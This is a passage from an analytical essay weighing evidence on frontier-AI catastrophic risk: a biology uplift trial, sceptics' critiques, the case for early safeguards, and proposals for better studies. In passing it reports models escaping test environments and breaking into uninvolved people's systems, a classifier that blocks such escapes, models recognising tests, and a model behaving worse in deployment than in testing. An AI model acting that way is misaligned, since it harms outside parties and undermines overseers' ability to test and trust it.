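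The most likely reading of the trial is that the models helped modestly, and a very large benefit is unlikely. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the main sequence of tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing it.

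The result applies to mid-2025 models, now several generations old, and to beginners with four hours of training in using them. The researchers warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. A trained biologist could spot a wrong sequence and ask a better question. But participants did not have to do some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps together.

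### What the sceptics argue

Sceptics of the dangers make different arguments. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks that since its first policy Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from AI already in use, including ordinary chatbot errors. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, she called its earlier stance a "veneer of safety" that the company had used for marketing. Her complaint fits the frameworks, whose thresholds start at mass death or enormous financial damage. But her argument is about priorities, and Anthropic has enough money to work on both kinds of harm.

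Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasts behind much of the preparation are far too high. He compared them with OpenAI's and Google's figures for the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in the companies' own work. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of rapid progress, was more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than these forecasts implied.

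Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do whole research projects alone, but it is less reassuring about hacking. Models improve fastest at tasks that clearly succeed or fail, as an attack on a computer does, while research is messy and often has no clear right answer. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thinks much more work is needed to understand what they can do.

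Other critics suspect the companies' motives. A warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its power, and strict rules can keep out smaller competitors. Critics made the second point in July when they accused the industry of regulatory capture. The suspicion is reasonable, although a warning can be true even if the company profits from it. Some of the companies' actions also don't fit the suspicion. The rules Anthropic proposed in June would apply only to companies with very large revenues or research budgets, which would spare most small competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, helped fund the biology trial, whose main result makes the danger look smaller.

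### The case for acting before proof

Those who want early preparation reply that safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for proof will be late. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without having established that the model needed them. Mowshowitz argued in *Claude 4 You* that a company that might soon need such protections already needs them. Anthropic activated the safeguards about twenty months after defining ASL-3 in detail in its first policy, and a new model generation can arrive in less time than that.

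But some safeguards take less time to build. A month after disclosing the July incidents, Anthropic had built and deployed a classifier that detects when a model aggressively tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The argument from lead times applies best to slow work, such as securing model weights against a foreign government. It is weaker as an excuse for not having safeguards that a company could have added in weeks, or as a reason to restrict users long before anyone knows whether the restriction is necessary.

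The reply also depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million, takes eight months to build and would prevent half of a $10 billion loss. Building it early is worthwhile if the chance of the danger arriving during those eight months is above 1%, since 1% of the $5 billion saved is $50 million. Preparing for something improbable can therefore be sensible. But the same calculation can justify almost any precaution if someone imagines a large enough loss, so the probability needs some evidence behind it. Safeguards also burden honest researchers whose questions a filter blocks and customers whose conversations a company stores.

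In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts part of this objection. He writes that laws drafted in 2023 or 2024 would have run a high risk of creating pointless requirements while missing the most important dangers, because nobody yet knew what form those would take. He thinks the risks are now clearly here, citing hacking as the main example, but writes only that biological risks "may soon follow". Companies face the same problem when they write their own rules. Hacking as such was not among the four dangers in Anthropic's February policy, but the company's most serious incidents of the year all happened in hacking exercises.

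Some also reply that people have mostly underestimated AI, so today's lack of proof should not reassure anyone. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of capability, so anyone who extended the earlier trends would have expected too little. But these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI cautions that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

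In the biology trial, however, experts and experienced forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. They predicted that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the central tasks, but only about 5% and 7% did. The record of underestimates is therefore a good reason to prepare early for better hacking, but it justifies less confidence in predictions about beginners' hands-on work.

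The last reply is that the summer's incidents were real. Models from two companies broke into systems belonging to people who had nothing to do with the tests. The incidents refute the claim that loss of control is only hypothetical, but they do not show that a model could kill thousands of people, and they are not evidence about pathogens. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, so a sceptic could reasonably conclude that the companies mainly need to be more careful. However, people will keep making configuration mistakes, and more capable models will be better at exploiting them.

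### Evidence that could change minds

Repeating the biology trial with current models would be the most useful single study, but it would need more participants. If about 7% of the people without AI succeeded again, each group would need roughly 300 people to give a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. If people with the latest models and proper training in using them still did no better than those without AI, companies would struggle to justify strict filters on beginners' questions. A success rate of 20% among the people using AI would make it hard for sceptics to call the danger hypothetical.

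Anthropic has complained that such trials finish only after stronger models have come out. Medical researchers deal with this problem by using platform trials, which keep running and add new treatments as they become available. An AI lab could add new models to a trial in the same way, recruiting a few people to work without AI in every round for comparison. The results would still lag behind the newest model, but by months instead of generations.

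Companies could make falsifiable predictions about alignment. Before a release, a company would publish how many unauthorised actions it expects per 100,000 tasks the model performs for its own staff, and embedded evaluators would count how many occur over the next three months. If the predictions held for several generations, people who distrust the tests would have to take them more seriously, even if the models often recognised that they were being tested. If another model behaved much worse in use than its tests had predicted, as Mythos 5 did, the company would have little basis for claiming that it was ready for the next one.
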